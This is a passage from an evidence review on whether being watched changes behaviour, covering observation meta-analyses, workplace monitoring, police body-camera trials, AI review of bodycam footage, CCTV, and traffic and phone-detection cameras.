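Real observers have a larger effect. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 results from 117 papers with 788,164 participants. The studies compared a control group with people whom others could observe, or who had at least some cue of being watched. They measured behavior such as donating, volunteering, voting, giving blood and cooperating in games played for money.

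The average correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.141, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. If equal numbers of watched and unwatched people were ranked together by generosity, about 57 of every 100 watched people would be in the more generous half, compared with 43 of every 100 unwatched people.

The average hides very large differences between studies, far more than chance would produce. Much depends on who is doing the watching.

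| Who was watching | Results pooled | Correlation | Watched people in the more generous half | Unwatched people in that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (only a cue, such as a picture of eyes) | 49 | 0.100 | 55 in 100 | 45 in 100 |
| Other participants | 45 | 0.154 | 58 in 100 | 42 in 100 |
| The experimenter | 12 | 0.200 | 60 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| An onlooker with no other role | 12 | 0.352 | 68 in 100 | 32 in 100 |

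Bradley and colleagues had expected the other participants to matter most, because they can reward generosity and punish selfishness. The strong result for mere onlookers surprised them, and they suggest that it reflects how intense the scrutiny was. In one study, observers stood directly behind people who were deciding how much to pay into a shared fund. An AI camera is constant but lacks the physical presence of a stranger standing close by, and it isn't obvious which row of the table it belongs in. The onlooker result also comes from only 12 studies, and it did not hold in an analysis that tested the various influences together.

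The correlation was also higher where people's choices could affect how others treated them later in the experiment (0.248) than where they could not (0.119). Both deterrence and reputation would predict this difference, though some effect seems to remain even when choices have no later consequences.

The correlation was 0.170 in the laboratory and 0.077 outside it, where it is equivalent to 54 people in 100 against 46. The lower figure may be the most relevant to public surveillance. Part of the gap may exist because an experimenter can make sure people notice the observer, while people on a street have other things to think about.

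The stakes are another reason for caution. In 91 of the results, people were giving away money the experimenter had just handed them, and they had earned it in only 10. Sharing a windfall is very different from deciding whether to hit a suspect or rob a shop. The experimenter also decided what counted as good behavior, so these studies measure conformity to a decent norm and can't show whether people would have conformed to a bad one just as readily. Norms also differ, and at least one paper, on charitable giving in Morocco, found that being observed reduced generosity.

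The effect also does not carry over reliably to other kinds of good conduct. *Green when seen?* tested whether people conserve more when others can physically see them, and found no support for the idea. It is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they could not hide a disappointing result.

### Monitored employees

Laboratory sessions are usually short, but employees may be monitored for years, with their pay and jobs at stake. This makes employees a closer match for the population Ellison has in mind. Separate trials have tested body cameras on police officers, who are also monitored employees.

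Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples of workers and experimental subjects. Employers mostly justify monitoring as a way to improve performance, but its correlation with performance was −0.01, with a margin of error that leaves little room for a useful effect in either direction. Monitored people were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in the laboratory. Examples of the laboratory work include undergraduates putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and others folding paper airplanes, so it is not very surprising that monitoring did not stress them.

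*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early draft covering 73 samples, found that monitored people did slightly better at their assigned tasks, with a correlation of 0.11. The gain did not appear where people were given no reason for the monitoring. It was clearest where the stated purpose was safety or administration, a category that includes police body cameras in the draft. Stress rose whatever the purpose. The team published an enlarged version in 2022, which found no evidence that monitoring improves performance but again found that it increases stress.

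Monitoring can improve performance in some workplaces even if its average effect is zero. *The Invisible Eye?* reports two field studies with data from call centers and links more frequent monitoring to better task performance. Siegel and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific target. In both cases, the employer could define and measure what it wanted.

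That may also help explain the zero result. Siegel and colleagues cite research showing that employees concentrate on the parts of the job their employer monitors and neglect the rest, so gains in one place cancel losses in another. AI surveillance would have the same problem. A police department that scans its footage for rudeness might get officers who are more polite but make fewer difficult stops, and its software would measure only the change in politeness.

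Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of electronic handwashing monitoring in hospitals because handwashing, unlike most work, is a single, well-defined act. Those studies would have been more favorable to monitoring. Much of what public cameras enforce, such as stopping at a red light, is closer to handwashing than to running a call center, so the null result on performance should not be assumed to apply to traffic cameras.

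### More monitoring, more misconduct

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with slightly more rule-breaking at work, which includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and mistreating colleagues. This finding conflicts most with the optimists' claim that monitoring improves behavior. The correlation was 0.09 across 11 samples with 2,815 people. If workers were lined up by how much they broke the rules, about 55 of every 100 monitored workers would be in the half with more misconduct, compared with 45 of every 100 unmonitored ones.

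This correlation does not prove that monitoring causes misconduct. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, and field studies in this area rarely assign monitoring at random. An employer with a theft problem is more likely to install cameras, which would produce the same correlation even if the cameras reduced theft. The measure is also weak because it relies on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues. People who resent being monitored might be more candid about misconduct.

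Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, tried to determine whether monitoring causes rule-breaking or rule-breaking leads companies to monitor. Monitored employees admitted to more rule-breaking, such as stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly, than unmonitored employees did. In an experiment, the researchers then told some people that they would work under electronic surveillance and gave everybody an opportunity to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more.

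Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring reduces people's sense of agency. Unsupervised employees know that it is their own decision whether to take a longer break or steal an office laptop. Monitored employees come to feel, without quite noticing it, that enforcing the rules is the system's job. They feel less responsible for what they do and become more willing to do things they would otherwise consider wrong. This differs from Foucault's account, in which watched prisoners police themselves.

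Siegel and colleagues prefer retaliation as an explanation. Employees take the monitoring as a sign of distrust, feel that the company has broken its side of the bargain, and retaliate. The two explanations are hard to separate. Thiel and colleagues found the effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly, but fair treatment would also give people less reason to retaliate. The cheating in the experiment fits lost responsibility somewhat better, since people would have little reason to retaliate against an employer by cheating on a test set by researchers.

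Neither explanation means that surveillance always backfires. Thiel's participants must have thought they could get away with cheating, since they did it while monitored. People, like the builder facing weak cameras, are most likely to behave worse where the monitoring is too lax to catch them. A brief experiment cannot show how long the loss of responsibility lasts.

### When the monitor is an AI

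Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier. They mostly concern call centers and simple clerical tasks, and in those years a machine usually collected the monitoring data and a supervisor read it. Ellison proposed that software also judge the data, at least until it raises an alarm.

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared AI and human monitoring in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (2024). In some experiments, participants came up with ideas while either a person or what they believed was an AI monitored and evaluated them. In others, they recalled being monitored in their own lives or imagined working in a call center. Participants felt less autonomy under AI monitoring than under human monitoring, complained about it more, and were more inclined to resist it. Those who had to come up with ideas also performed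 worse when they believed an AI was monitoring them.

Less autonomy seems similar to the reduced agency that Thiel and colleagues blame for rule-breaking. If the two are the same, software might weaken people's sense of responsibility more than a human supervisor does. This is a guess, because Schlund and Zitek measured complaints, performance and intentions to resist, not honesty. On the other hand, software can watch everyone all the time, which a supervisor cannot do, and an experiment in which people generate ideas for a few minutes would not show the effect of being caught every time.

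People resisted less when they believed the AI was meant to help them improve, not to judge them. That would be hard to claim of Ellison's system, since it sends alerts about an officer to his chief.

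## Randomized trials of police body cameras, with and without AI review

Body cameras offer the most direct test of whether police behave better when recorded, because researchers can compare what officers do with and without them. Diamandis's main evidence is a body-camera trial in Rialto, California. He credits it with a 60% fall in the use of force and an 88% fall in complaints, and writes that replications at ten more police forces largely confirm it. Ellison's proposal adds AI review of the footage, which hardly anybody watches otherwise. Researchers have run a few trials of software that reviews all of it.

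### Rialto, 2012–13

Rialto has about 100,000 residents. Its police department had 115 sworn officers, and all 54 who worked front-line patrol took part in the trial, which began on 13 February 2012 and ran for a year. Each week, the researchers used a computer to randomly choose which 12-hour shifts would have cameras. Officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and went without them on the other 499. When they wore cameras, they recorded nearly every encounter with the public and told people that they were being filmed.

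The department counted a use of force when an officer went beyond a basic hold, for example with pepper spray, a baton, a Taser or a dog. The counts came from officers' own reports. They show whether an officer used force, but not how much or whether it was justified.

| | Year before the trial | Trial year | Camera shifts | Other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | about 60 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
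| Complaints | 24 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Diamandis's figures, a 58% fall in the use of force and an 88% fall in complaints, both compare the trial year with the year before in one police department, with no similar department for comparison. The trial's randomized comparison was between shifts with cameras and shifts without them. Officers used force about half as often on camera shifts, but complaints were no lower.

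Twenty-five incidents are too few to tell us much about the cameras' effect. If cameras made no difference, whether an incident happened on a shift with cameras or without would be roughly a coin toss. Twenty-five tosses give a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 about one time in nine, and researchers usually want a chance of one in twenty or less before they rule out luck. If five of the 17 incidents had happened on camera shifts instead, the camera shifts would have had more incidents, 13 to 12.

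The researchers estimated that officers used force 2.08 times as often without cameras, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 4.78. That range includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a nearly fivefold difference. But a second test, based on uses of force per 1,000 contacts with the public, did find a statistically significant difference. Three complaints are too few for a comparison between shifts.

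The before-and-after figures are based on larger numbers, but the cameras may not explain all of the change. The published percentages imply that Rialto had about 50 complaints in 2010 and 24 in 2011, so complaints had already halved before the cameras arrived. Use of force had been declining slowly, from about 70 incidents in 2009 to 65 and then 60, and the drop to 25 is much too steep to be a continuation of that trend. However, Rialto's police chief managed the experiment himself. Officers who knew how much he cared about it had a reason to be careful, and perhaps also to leave minor scuffles out of their reports. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out changes in reporting.

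The same 54 officers also worked both kinds of shift. An officer who gets used to explaining himself on camera may keep doing so without one. That would reduce force on the shifts without cameras, and the trial's results would understate the effect of cameras. The researchers thought this had happened, because half of a normal year's shifts would have produced about 30 uses of force and the shifts without cameras produced only 17. They argued that if a difference showed up despite this spillover, the true effect was probably larger.

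They may be right, but accepting this argument means losing the main advantage of a randomized trial. If cameras changed how officers behaved on every shift, only the comparison with earlier years can show the full effect, and that comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of a determined chief.

### Ten more trials

Two of the Rialto researchers, Barak Ariel and Alex Sutherland, then helped organize trials elsewhere with the same design. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten of them, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts at eight police forces, two of which ran trials in two areas each. None of the ten matches Rialto's numbers of officers and shifts, so Rialto seems not to be among them.

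On average, the cameras had no effect on the use of force, but the results of the ten trials varied more than chance would usually produce. The raw counts are grouped here by result. The letters are codes that the researchers used to hide the locations.

| Trials | Uses of force on camera shifts | Uses of force on other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| B, D and H | 76 | 140 |
| F | 363 | 363 |
| A, C, E and I | 255 | 214 |
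| J and K | 91 | 44 |
| All ten | 785 | 761 |

Diamandis's statement about the replications is wrong about the use of force. Taken alone, B, D and H would seem to confirm Rialto, but J and K, which together recorded more incidents than Rialto did, would seem to show that cameras double the use of force.

The forces also seem to have counted different things. Site F recorded 726 uses of force in 1,886 arrests, while site H recorded 54 in 2,591. Ariel and colleagues tried to apply one definition everywhere, covering any physical restraint beyond verbal commands, and point out that comparisons within a force remain valid even if its definition is unusual. But site F supplies almost half of all the incidents, so a simple total of the counts largely reflects what happened there.

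The increase in assaults reported in the paper's title was a surprise. Officers reported 196 assaults on camera shifts and 177 on the others. They also made slightly fewer arrests on camera shifts, so the rate was 15% higher, at 25 assaults per 1,000 arrests compared with 22. At the two smallest sites, officers reported seven assaults with cameras and one without. If those eight assaults are excluded, the increase is no longer statistically significant.

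Ariel and colleagues suggest several explanations. Officers who have video of an assault may be more willing to report it, in which case violence did not increase. Or officers who hold back because of the camera may leave themselves open to attack. If so, the restraint that cameras are meant to produce also leads to attacks on officers, which a count of officers' misconduct would miss.

### Complaints fell with and without cameras

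Diamandis's claim about complaints has better support. *Contagious Accountability*, by Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, compared complaints at seven sites, one of which has exactly the same figures as Rialto. Citizens filed 1,539 complaints against officers in the year before the trials. During the trials, complaints fell 93%, to 113 when adjusted to a full year. But shifts with cameras drew about as many complaints as shifts without them, with unadjusted counts of 27 and 30.

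The researchers think officers learned from the camera shifts how they were expected to behave and then behaved that way on every shift, so that accountability spread through whole departments. They also reason that if complaints fell on shifts without cameras too, the change more likely came from officers than from suspects. A suspect stopped on one of those shifts faces no camera and gets no warning about one, so he has no reason to be more polite than before, whereas the officer wore a camera the day before and will wear one again.

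This argument is sensible but assumes that the cameras caused the fall. None of the seven sites had a comparison force without cameras. A department that changed how it recorded complaints, or made them harder to file, would see the same fall on both kinds of shift. Ariel and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, but consider it highly implausible that every force did this just in time for the trials. They also say that, "perhaps naively", they find it hard to think of another explanation for so large a fall.

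Some of the evidence for their view comes from another American trial, described favorably in *Body-worn Cameras* on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's list of rated programs. Officers who wore cameras received fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of force than officers who did not. Officers without cameras also received fewer complaints if they worked in the same districts as colleagues with cameras than if they worked in districts with no cameras. The seven sites had no comparison with camera-free districts. This result makes some spillover between officers more believable, though not necessarily a 93% drop.

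Fewer complaints also don't necessarily mean better policing. Video might discourage people from making false or exaggerated complaints, or it might discourage people with real complaints who expect the footage to favor the officer. The researchers had no data on what the complaints were about. They mention a separate study by Ariel in which complaints about force fell but complaints about other misconduct rose.

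### Who decides when the camera records

The team thinks force fell in some places and doubled in others mainly because not all officers followed the rules. The plan required officers to keep the camera running throughout the shift, with a few exceptions such as talks with informants, and to warn everyone they met that they were being recorded. Some officers instead chose when to record.

The follow-up analysis, as summarized by CrimeSolutions, found that where officers followed the plan, they used force 37% less on camera shifts than on other shifts. Where they chose for themselves when to turn the camera on, they used force 71% more. Where they departed further from the random assignment, leaving cameras off on camera shifts or using them on other shifts, the analysis found no effect. One possible reason for the 71% increase is that an officer who starts recording only when a stop is already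 going badly may inflame it, and misses the calming effect of announcing the camera at the start.

But nobody randomly assigned officers to obey or disobey the plan. Places where they obeyed it may have had stricter sergeants or calmer streets, which could also have affected how officers responded to a camera. After getting a result they called a puzzle, the researchers divided the ten trials into three groups to look for an explanation, which left only a few trials in each group. CrimeSolutions still rates the cameras in these trials "Ineffective" based on the overall averages.

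If the explanation is right, it supports one feature of Ellison's design, a camera that officers cannot really turn off. In the trials, though, officers knew the camera was running and told the public it was.

### Washington and the wider evidence

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports on a trial with 2,224 Washington, DC, police officers, about 40 times as many as in Rialto. The effects on force, civilian complaints, other police activity, and the outcomes of court cases were all very small and statistically insignificant.

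The Washington researchers assigned cameras to individual officers instead of shifts, so no officer switched between the two conditions. Spillover remains a problem, because officers with and without cameras attend the same incidents. In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel and colleagues argue that assigning cameras to individuals makes it worse, since most responses that lead to a complaint involve at least one or two backup officers. If one of them wears a camera, everybody at the scene is on film. The Washington result is therefore strong evidence that giving an officer a camera does not make him behave differently from colleagues without one, but weaker evidence that cameras had no effect on the department as a whole.

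Other trials had mixed results. In a trial with the state police in Santa Catarina, Brazil, cameras de-escalated encounters with citizens and made police reports more accurate. CrimeSolutions rates another American program "Promising" because complaints fell, even though officers with cameras used more force than those without. Officers with cameras also initiated fewer encounters, which could reduce complaints even if they treated the people they stopped no better.

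In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues published the main systematic review, which covered 30 studies. They concluded that cameras, as police departments were using them, had no consistent effect on officers' use of force or on most other behavior by officers and citizens. Complaints fell, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers were treating people better or people were reporting less. They thought that limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force, but wanted more evidence.

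A year later, Morgan Williams and colleagues added the newest and largest trials and reached a more favorable conclusion. They estimated that cameras reduce complaints by about 17% and use of force by nearly 10%, and that the benefits are worth about five times the costs. These reductions are far smaller than those in Rialto, but they would matter in a large country.

Small reductions in force would also be easy to miss. The ten trials together recorded 1,546 uses of force, which gives at best about an even chance of detecting a 10% fall. A finding of "no significant effect" in a trial of that size is therefore compatible with a modest improvement, but not with anything like a 60% fall in force across departments, the figure Diamandis gives.

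### Software that reviews the footage

Body cameras may have had little effect because so little of the footage is reviewed. Michael White, a criminologist and former deputy sheriff who has studied the cameras for more than a decade, estimates that departments often review less than 5% of it. In *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, an interview with Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded his research, he argues that many of the benefits depend on review. This fits Bentham's expectation that people would test an inspector and relax once they found him inattentive. If the lack of review explains the null results, they are evidence against cameras without review, and Ellison's system might still work.

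Several American departments have tried Truleo, the closest thing to that system that researchers have tested. It transcribes officers' recorded speech, searches it for keywords and interprets its meaning, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police to use AI to review body camera footage*. It flags swearing, insults and threats for supervisors, and rates encounters for professionalism. It can also email praise to officers who do especially well. The police chief in Alameda, California, told NHPR in *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) that he also uses it to find officers who stayed calm while somebody swore at them, which supervisors would otherwise never hear about.

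Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led two randomized trials of the software, one with the police in Aurora, Colorado, and one with the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the results. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

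In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), the software reduced substandard conduct. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* puts the drop at 57% among 220 officers between July and December 2023, counting profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language. In Richland County, which had no outside overseer, the improvement was instead an increase in highly professional behavior. An early summary of the research reported that such behavior nearly doubled among deputies who could see and use the software's evaluations. Stirm Group, in publicity for Truleo, gives the increase as 82% and the number of deputies as 180.

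The researchers call the findings "mixed but positive", which is fair. They highlight a decrease in bad conduct at one agency and an increase in good conduct at the other, but don't highlight both improvements at either agency. They suggest that the agencies' circumstances explain the difference, which is plausible because officers under a consent decree have more to fear from a recorded insult, but two agencies are too few to test this. The Denver Post also describes the 57% as a drop over six months, not as a difference between officers with and without the software, so it may include changes that would have happened anyway.

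*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, by White and his Arizona State University colleague Aili Malm, reports a trial that measured force and complaints as well as how officers talk. It took place in two smaller departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which had just under 100 officers between them. Officers were randomly assigned to work with or without Truleo for six months. Those with Truleo earned more ratings for high professionalism in both departments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but this finding did not reliably hold after a correction for the number of tests.

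That correction matters here because the researchers compared the groups on at least six measures (professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations) in two departments, which makes 12 comparisons. If the software had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

Like the Rialto trial, this one had the problem of few incidents. If officers used force as often as Rialto's did before their trial, 100 officers would do so about 55 times in six months, and here the incidents were divided between two departments and two groups. White and his colleagues conclude that Truleo "may hold promise", and their evidence does not justify a stronger claim. They do not highlight any reduction in complaints. They also planned a trial at a third agency, the much larger Arizona Department of Public Safety,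 which could better test the effect on use of force.

Arnold Ventures paid for the Arizona trial. Its *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review* records that it also funded research on automated review in Colorado and South Carolina. The foundation discloses that it has given money to Truleo and to local governments that wanted to use Truleo's product. The university researchers are independent of the company, and a biased team would not have wanted to publish the weak Arizona results, but the same foundation has supported both the product and most of the evidence about it.

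### What the software rewards

In these trials, the software that was supposed to improve professionalism also measured it. Speed cameras also do both, but professionalism lacks the obvious definition that speed has. Adams told NHPR that Truleo uses a formula that gives officers points for professionalism if they use more than 25 words to explain something. Some officers admitted to his team that they deliberately played by the software's rules. White found much the same in Arizona, where officers were "acutely aware" of what to say to receive the congratulatory email.

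Whether this is a problem depends on what the rules reward. White regards it as a success because officers still explain themselves, even if they do it to get an email, and research suggests that explaining makes trouble less likely. The psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and her team at Stanford studied nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland, California. Their model could predict from the officer's first 45 or so words whether a stop would end in a search, handcuffs or an arrest. Stops were more likely to escalate when the officer began with orders instead of reasons. This is a correlation, and officers may give more orders when they already expect trouble, but it suggests that the software measures something relevant to how stops turn out.

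Adams was less sure what to make of it and asked, "Does it matter that there's not a true change of heart?" It may not matter much to the driver at the roadside, but it would matter if the department stopped using the software. It would also matter in any part of the job that the software doesn't score, since monitored employees tend to neglect those parts. An officer could earn a good score by courteously explaining an unlawful search in 40 words, while one who shouts "get down" to protect a bystander has no time for a 25-word explanation.

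Independent observers could check whether the scores correspond to better policing. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested software on recordings that trained observers had already coded for a trial of de-escalation training, and all five of the software's measures correlated with the observers' coding. That is encouraging, but software that agrees with observers when officers aren't trying to raise their scores can still be easy to fool when they are. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the product's claimed benefits before departments adopt it.

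Any benefit in the Arizona trial could have come from coaching instead of deterrence. The researchers compared the two groups on Truleo's ratings, so the software presumably analyzed the control officers' recordings as well. If so, the software monitored both groups, and the trial compared officers who took part in the feedback with officers who did not. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, also describes the process as a kind of coaching, comparing officers who watch their footage in the car to athletes reviewing last night's game.

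This would still be a useful product, but Ellison described a different one, in which an alarm goes to a chief and officers behave because they fear the alarm.

### Live alerts

Truleo analyzes recordings after officers upload them, while Ellison promised that headquarters would see misconduct as it happened. The trials therefore tested only whether review changes officers' later behavior, not whether a chief can stop misconduct in progress.

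Live intervention would also need software that can interpret video. Truleo works from sound, and an officer can beat somebody without saying anything that violates a rule about language. In September 2026, two years after Ellison told analysts that AI would be constantly monitoring the video, researchers found that AI models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details of police recordings, such as whether an officer had handcuffed somebody or drawn a gun (Princeton Engineering, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 2026). Models are improving quickly, so this may soon change.

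Before the trial in Rialto, police had about 43,000 recorded contacts with the public a year and used force in about 65 of them. Suppose software detects three-quarters of those incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other contacts. The chief would then get about 49 correct alerts and 430 false ones a year. That is roughly one correct alert a week and more than one false alarm a day, which a department could probably handle.

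However, most of the correct alerts would show lawful force, so the chief would still have to judge each one within seconds and reach the officer by radio. The system would also miss 16 incidents, and they might not be the mild ones. The false-alarm rate is a guess, and at 5% there would be about six false alarms a day. No published trial has measured how often live alerts are right, how quickly anyone responds, or whether the response prevents an injury.

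### Departments that gave it up

Aurora had already stopped using Truleo when the first results, including the 57% drop in bad language, came out. Its one-year, $250,000 contract ended in March 2024, and the city did not renew it. The software's main supporter was Art Acevedo, the interim chief who brought it in. CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage* reported that he had previously worked for Truleo. He said that the city had begun discussing the contract before he arrived. Denver7 reported that his last day would be 22 January, about two months before the contract ended.

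Police unions ended AI review elsewhere. In Seattle, the officers' guild learned from media reports in early 2023 that the department was trying Truleo. "They were indeed spying on us," its president, Mike Solan, told NHPR. He said he did not oppose the product itself but wanted to negotiate how the department used it. The department canceled the contract. Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, reported that it did so within weeks of a camera accidentally recording a union official laughing and joking after an officer had killed a young woman. The city council later set aside $250,000 for the software, but as of September 2024 the department had not resumed using it.

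The police chief in Vallejo, California, also dropped Truleo under union pressure in 2023. Truleo's contract had required it to send the city regular reports on the highest- and lowest-scoring encounters, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023).

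## Before-and-after studies of cameras in streets and on roads

Ellison and Diamandis both claim that cameras make citizens as well as police behave better. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies, because governments rarely choose camera sites at random. Cameras have had no clear effect on street violence, but the rate at which they catch drivers holding phones has fallen by about 90% in one Australian state.

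### The 13% figure

Diamandis relies on a single study of the general public, which he says linked CCTV to about 13% less crime overall and over a third less in places such as car parks. Both figures are accurate. The study, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), pooled 76 evaluations from forty years of research, mostly from Britain and the United States. Each counted crimes in an area with cameras and in a comparison area, before and after the cameras were installed. A Swedish government agency that does not sell cameras paid for the work and published an earlier version, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2018).

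The calculation is like the earlier example of two car parks, where thefts fell from 100 to 80 with cameras and from 100 to 90 without them. The researchers divide the change in the comparison area by the change in the camera area, here 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125. A ratio above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the area with cameras. Dividing 1 by that ratio gives 0.89, which is the same 11% reduction as before. The average ratio across the 76 studies was 1.14, or 12 to 13% less crime depending on the rounding.

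If a district would have 1,000 recorded crimes a year without cameras, a 13% reduction would prevent 130 of them. The margin of error on the average runs from about 65 to 180 crimes prevented.

The average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular district, however, because the results differed far more than chance would explain. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, rated the review's methods "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in the studies it pooled, but still considered it the best evidence available. By contrast, the College of Policing, the British police's professional body, rates the evidence for an overall reduction as very strong in *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*.

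### What Diamandis left out

Diamandis did not mention that the cameras had no clear effect on violent crime, or on crime in city and town centers.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| City and town centers | 33 | No clear effect |
| Violent crime in any setting | 29 | No clear effect |
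| Cameras alone | 36 | No clear effect |
| Cameras plus several other measures | 14 | 34% lower |

Cameras may still affect violent crime, even though researchers found no clear effect. If 200 of the district's 1,000 crimes were violent, the best estimate is that cameras would prevent about 10 of them, but the margin of error runs from 28 fewer violent crimes to 10 more. When cameras were used alone, the reduction was about 8% and close to statistically significant.

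The last row of the table also makes the car-park result harder to interpret. Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024) summarizes an earlier version of the review, in which the car parks had also gained measures such as guards, lighting and fencing, so nobody can say how much the cameras contributed. Piza and his colleagues concluded that cities should aim cameras narrowly at vehicle and property crime and not use them as a "stand-alone" measure, although Diamandis cites their work in support of watching everybody everywhere.

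He also left out the finding most favorable to AI. Crime was 15% lower where staff monitored the cameras live, while cameras that only recorded had almost no effect (2%, well within the margin of error). Bentham would have predicted this difference, and it is the best reason to think that software monitoring every feed might reduce crime more than the cameras of the past forty years have.

But some of the apparent benefit of live monitoring may come from the cameras being in Britain. Cameras did better there than elsewhere, and according to Gaffney and colleagues, none of the British evaluations was of a system known to be unmonitored. Live monitoring also needs somebody to respond. A study of 13 English schemes found that control-room staff often had no direct line to the police. Those without one had to call the emergency number like anyone else when they saw a crime, and the police gave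 their calls no priority.

The studies also don't show that people behaved better because they felt watched. The College of Policing lists several ways that cameras might reduce crime, including more arrests and more careful citizens, and notes that none of the studies tested them. Cameras can also reveal crimes that nobody would have reported, which makes them look less effective than they are.

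A 2017 review by Gustav Alexandrie, limited to randomized and natural experiments, makes the pattern less certain still. According to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, it found that cameras reduced crime by 24 to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but had no effect in parking facilities. These findings are nearly the reverse of the larger review's, though they rest on far fewer studies.

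### Crime that moves elsewhere

A thief who sees a camera may steal around the corner instead, which criminologists call displacement. If 40 of the 130 crimes prevented in the district happened a few streets away, the net reduction would be 90 crimes.

Displacement can also make cameras appear to reduce crime when they only move it. Suppose two neighboring districts would each have 1,000 crimes, but cameras in the first district push 50 of its crimes into the second. The first would then have 950 crimes and the second 1,050. A researcher who used the second district as the comparison area would conclude that cameras had reduced crime by almost 10%, although the total had not changed.

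Careful studies avoid this by measuring a nearby area separately from a more distant comparison area. Of the 50 studies in the review that could check for displacement, only six found any. This supports the optimists, although such studies would not detect burglars who move across town or switch to online fraud.

### Speed cameras

The optimists have a much stronger case on the roads. Monash University's accident researchers have evaluated the traffic cameras of Queensland, Australia, since 2009. They estimate that in 2022 the cameras prevented 465 crashes causing death or serious injury, a reduction of 6.8%, in a state of about five million people, according to Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Road safety research reports*. The researchers had to estimate how many crashes would have happened without cameras, but their result concerns deaths and injuries, which matter more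 than fines.

Monash estimated larger reductions for earlier years, 11.9% for 2018–19 and 7.1% for 2020–21, according to Queensland Government reports. Mobile speed cameras accounted for more than 90% of the benefit in 2020–21 because they cover most of the places where crashes happen.

Drivers slow down for cameras they know about. New South Wales brought back warning signs before and after its mobile speed cameras. NSW Government's *Fines plummet on return of warning signs for mobile speed cameras* (2023) reported that one in 311 passing vehicles got a fine in May and June 2022, and one in 1,663 a year later, when the signs were back. Speeding at the cameras had fallen by about four-fifths. The figures don't measure whether drivers sped up again a kilometer down the road. If they did, the drop in fines overstates how much their driving improved.

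Average-speed cameras time a vehicle between two points, so drivers can't avoid being caught by braking only at the camera. During a trial on a 16-kilometer stretch of the Hume Highway, the share of cars and other light vehicles caught speeding fell from one in 138 to one in 214 between May and July, according to the NSW Government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved*.

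Despite decades of speed cameras, most drivers do not seem to have formed a habit of obeying the speed limit. In a 2024 survey of 926 Queensland motorists, 48% admitted to regularly driving up to 10 kilometers per hour over the limit, and another 18% admitted to regularly exceeding it by more. These drivers resemble Becker's offender, who weighs each opportunity separately, more than they resemble Foucault's prisoner.

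### Cameras that detect phones and seat belts

Australia's phone-detection cameras are the largest working example of AI surveillance used to punish ordinary people. Detecting a phone in a driver's hand requires software that can interpret a photograph, whereas speed cameras need only a radar or a timer. New South Wales ran a pilot in the first half of 2019 and began issuing fines in March 2020.

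| Period | Drivers in New South Wales caught with a phone |
|---|---|
| Pilot, January to June 2019 | 1 in 82 |
| Start of enforcement, 2020 | 1 in 400 |
| 2022 | 1 in 585 |
| 2025 | About 1 in 1,200 |

The figures for the pilot and for 2022 are from Transport for NSW's *NSW Automated Enforcement Camera Programs*, and WhichCar reported the other two from the agency's data. In *World First Bidirectional Enforcement in New South Wales* (2026), Acusensus, which supplies the cameras, claims a 93% reduction in illegal phone use. The arithmetic is right if measured from the pilot, but the pilot figure counts drivers the cameras detected, while the later figures count drivers who got a penalty, which is a stricter test. The reduction since enforcement began is two-thirds.

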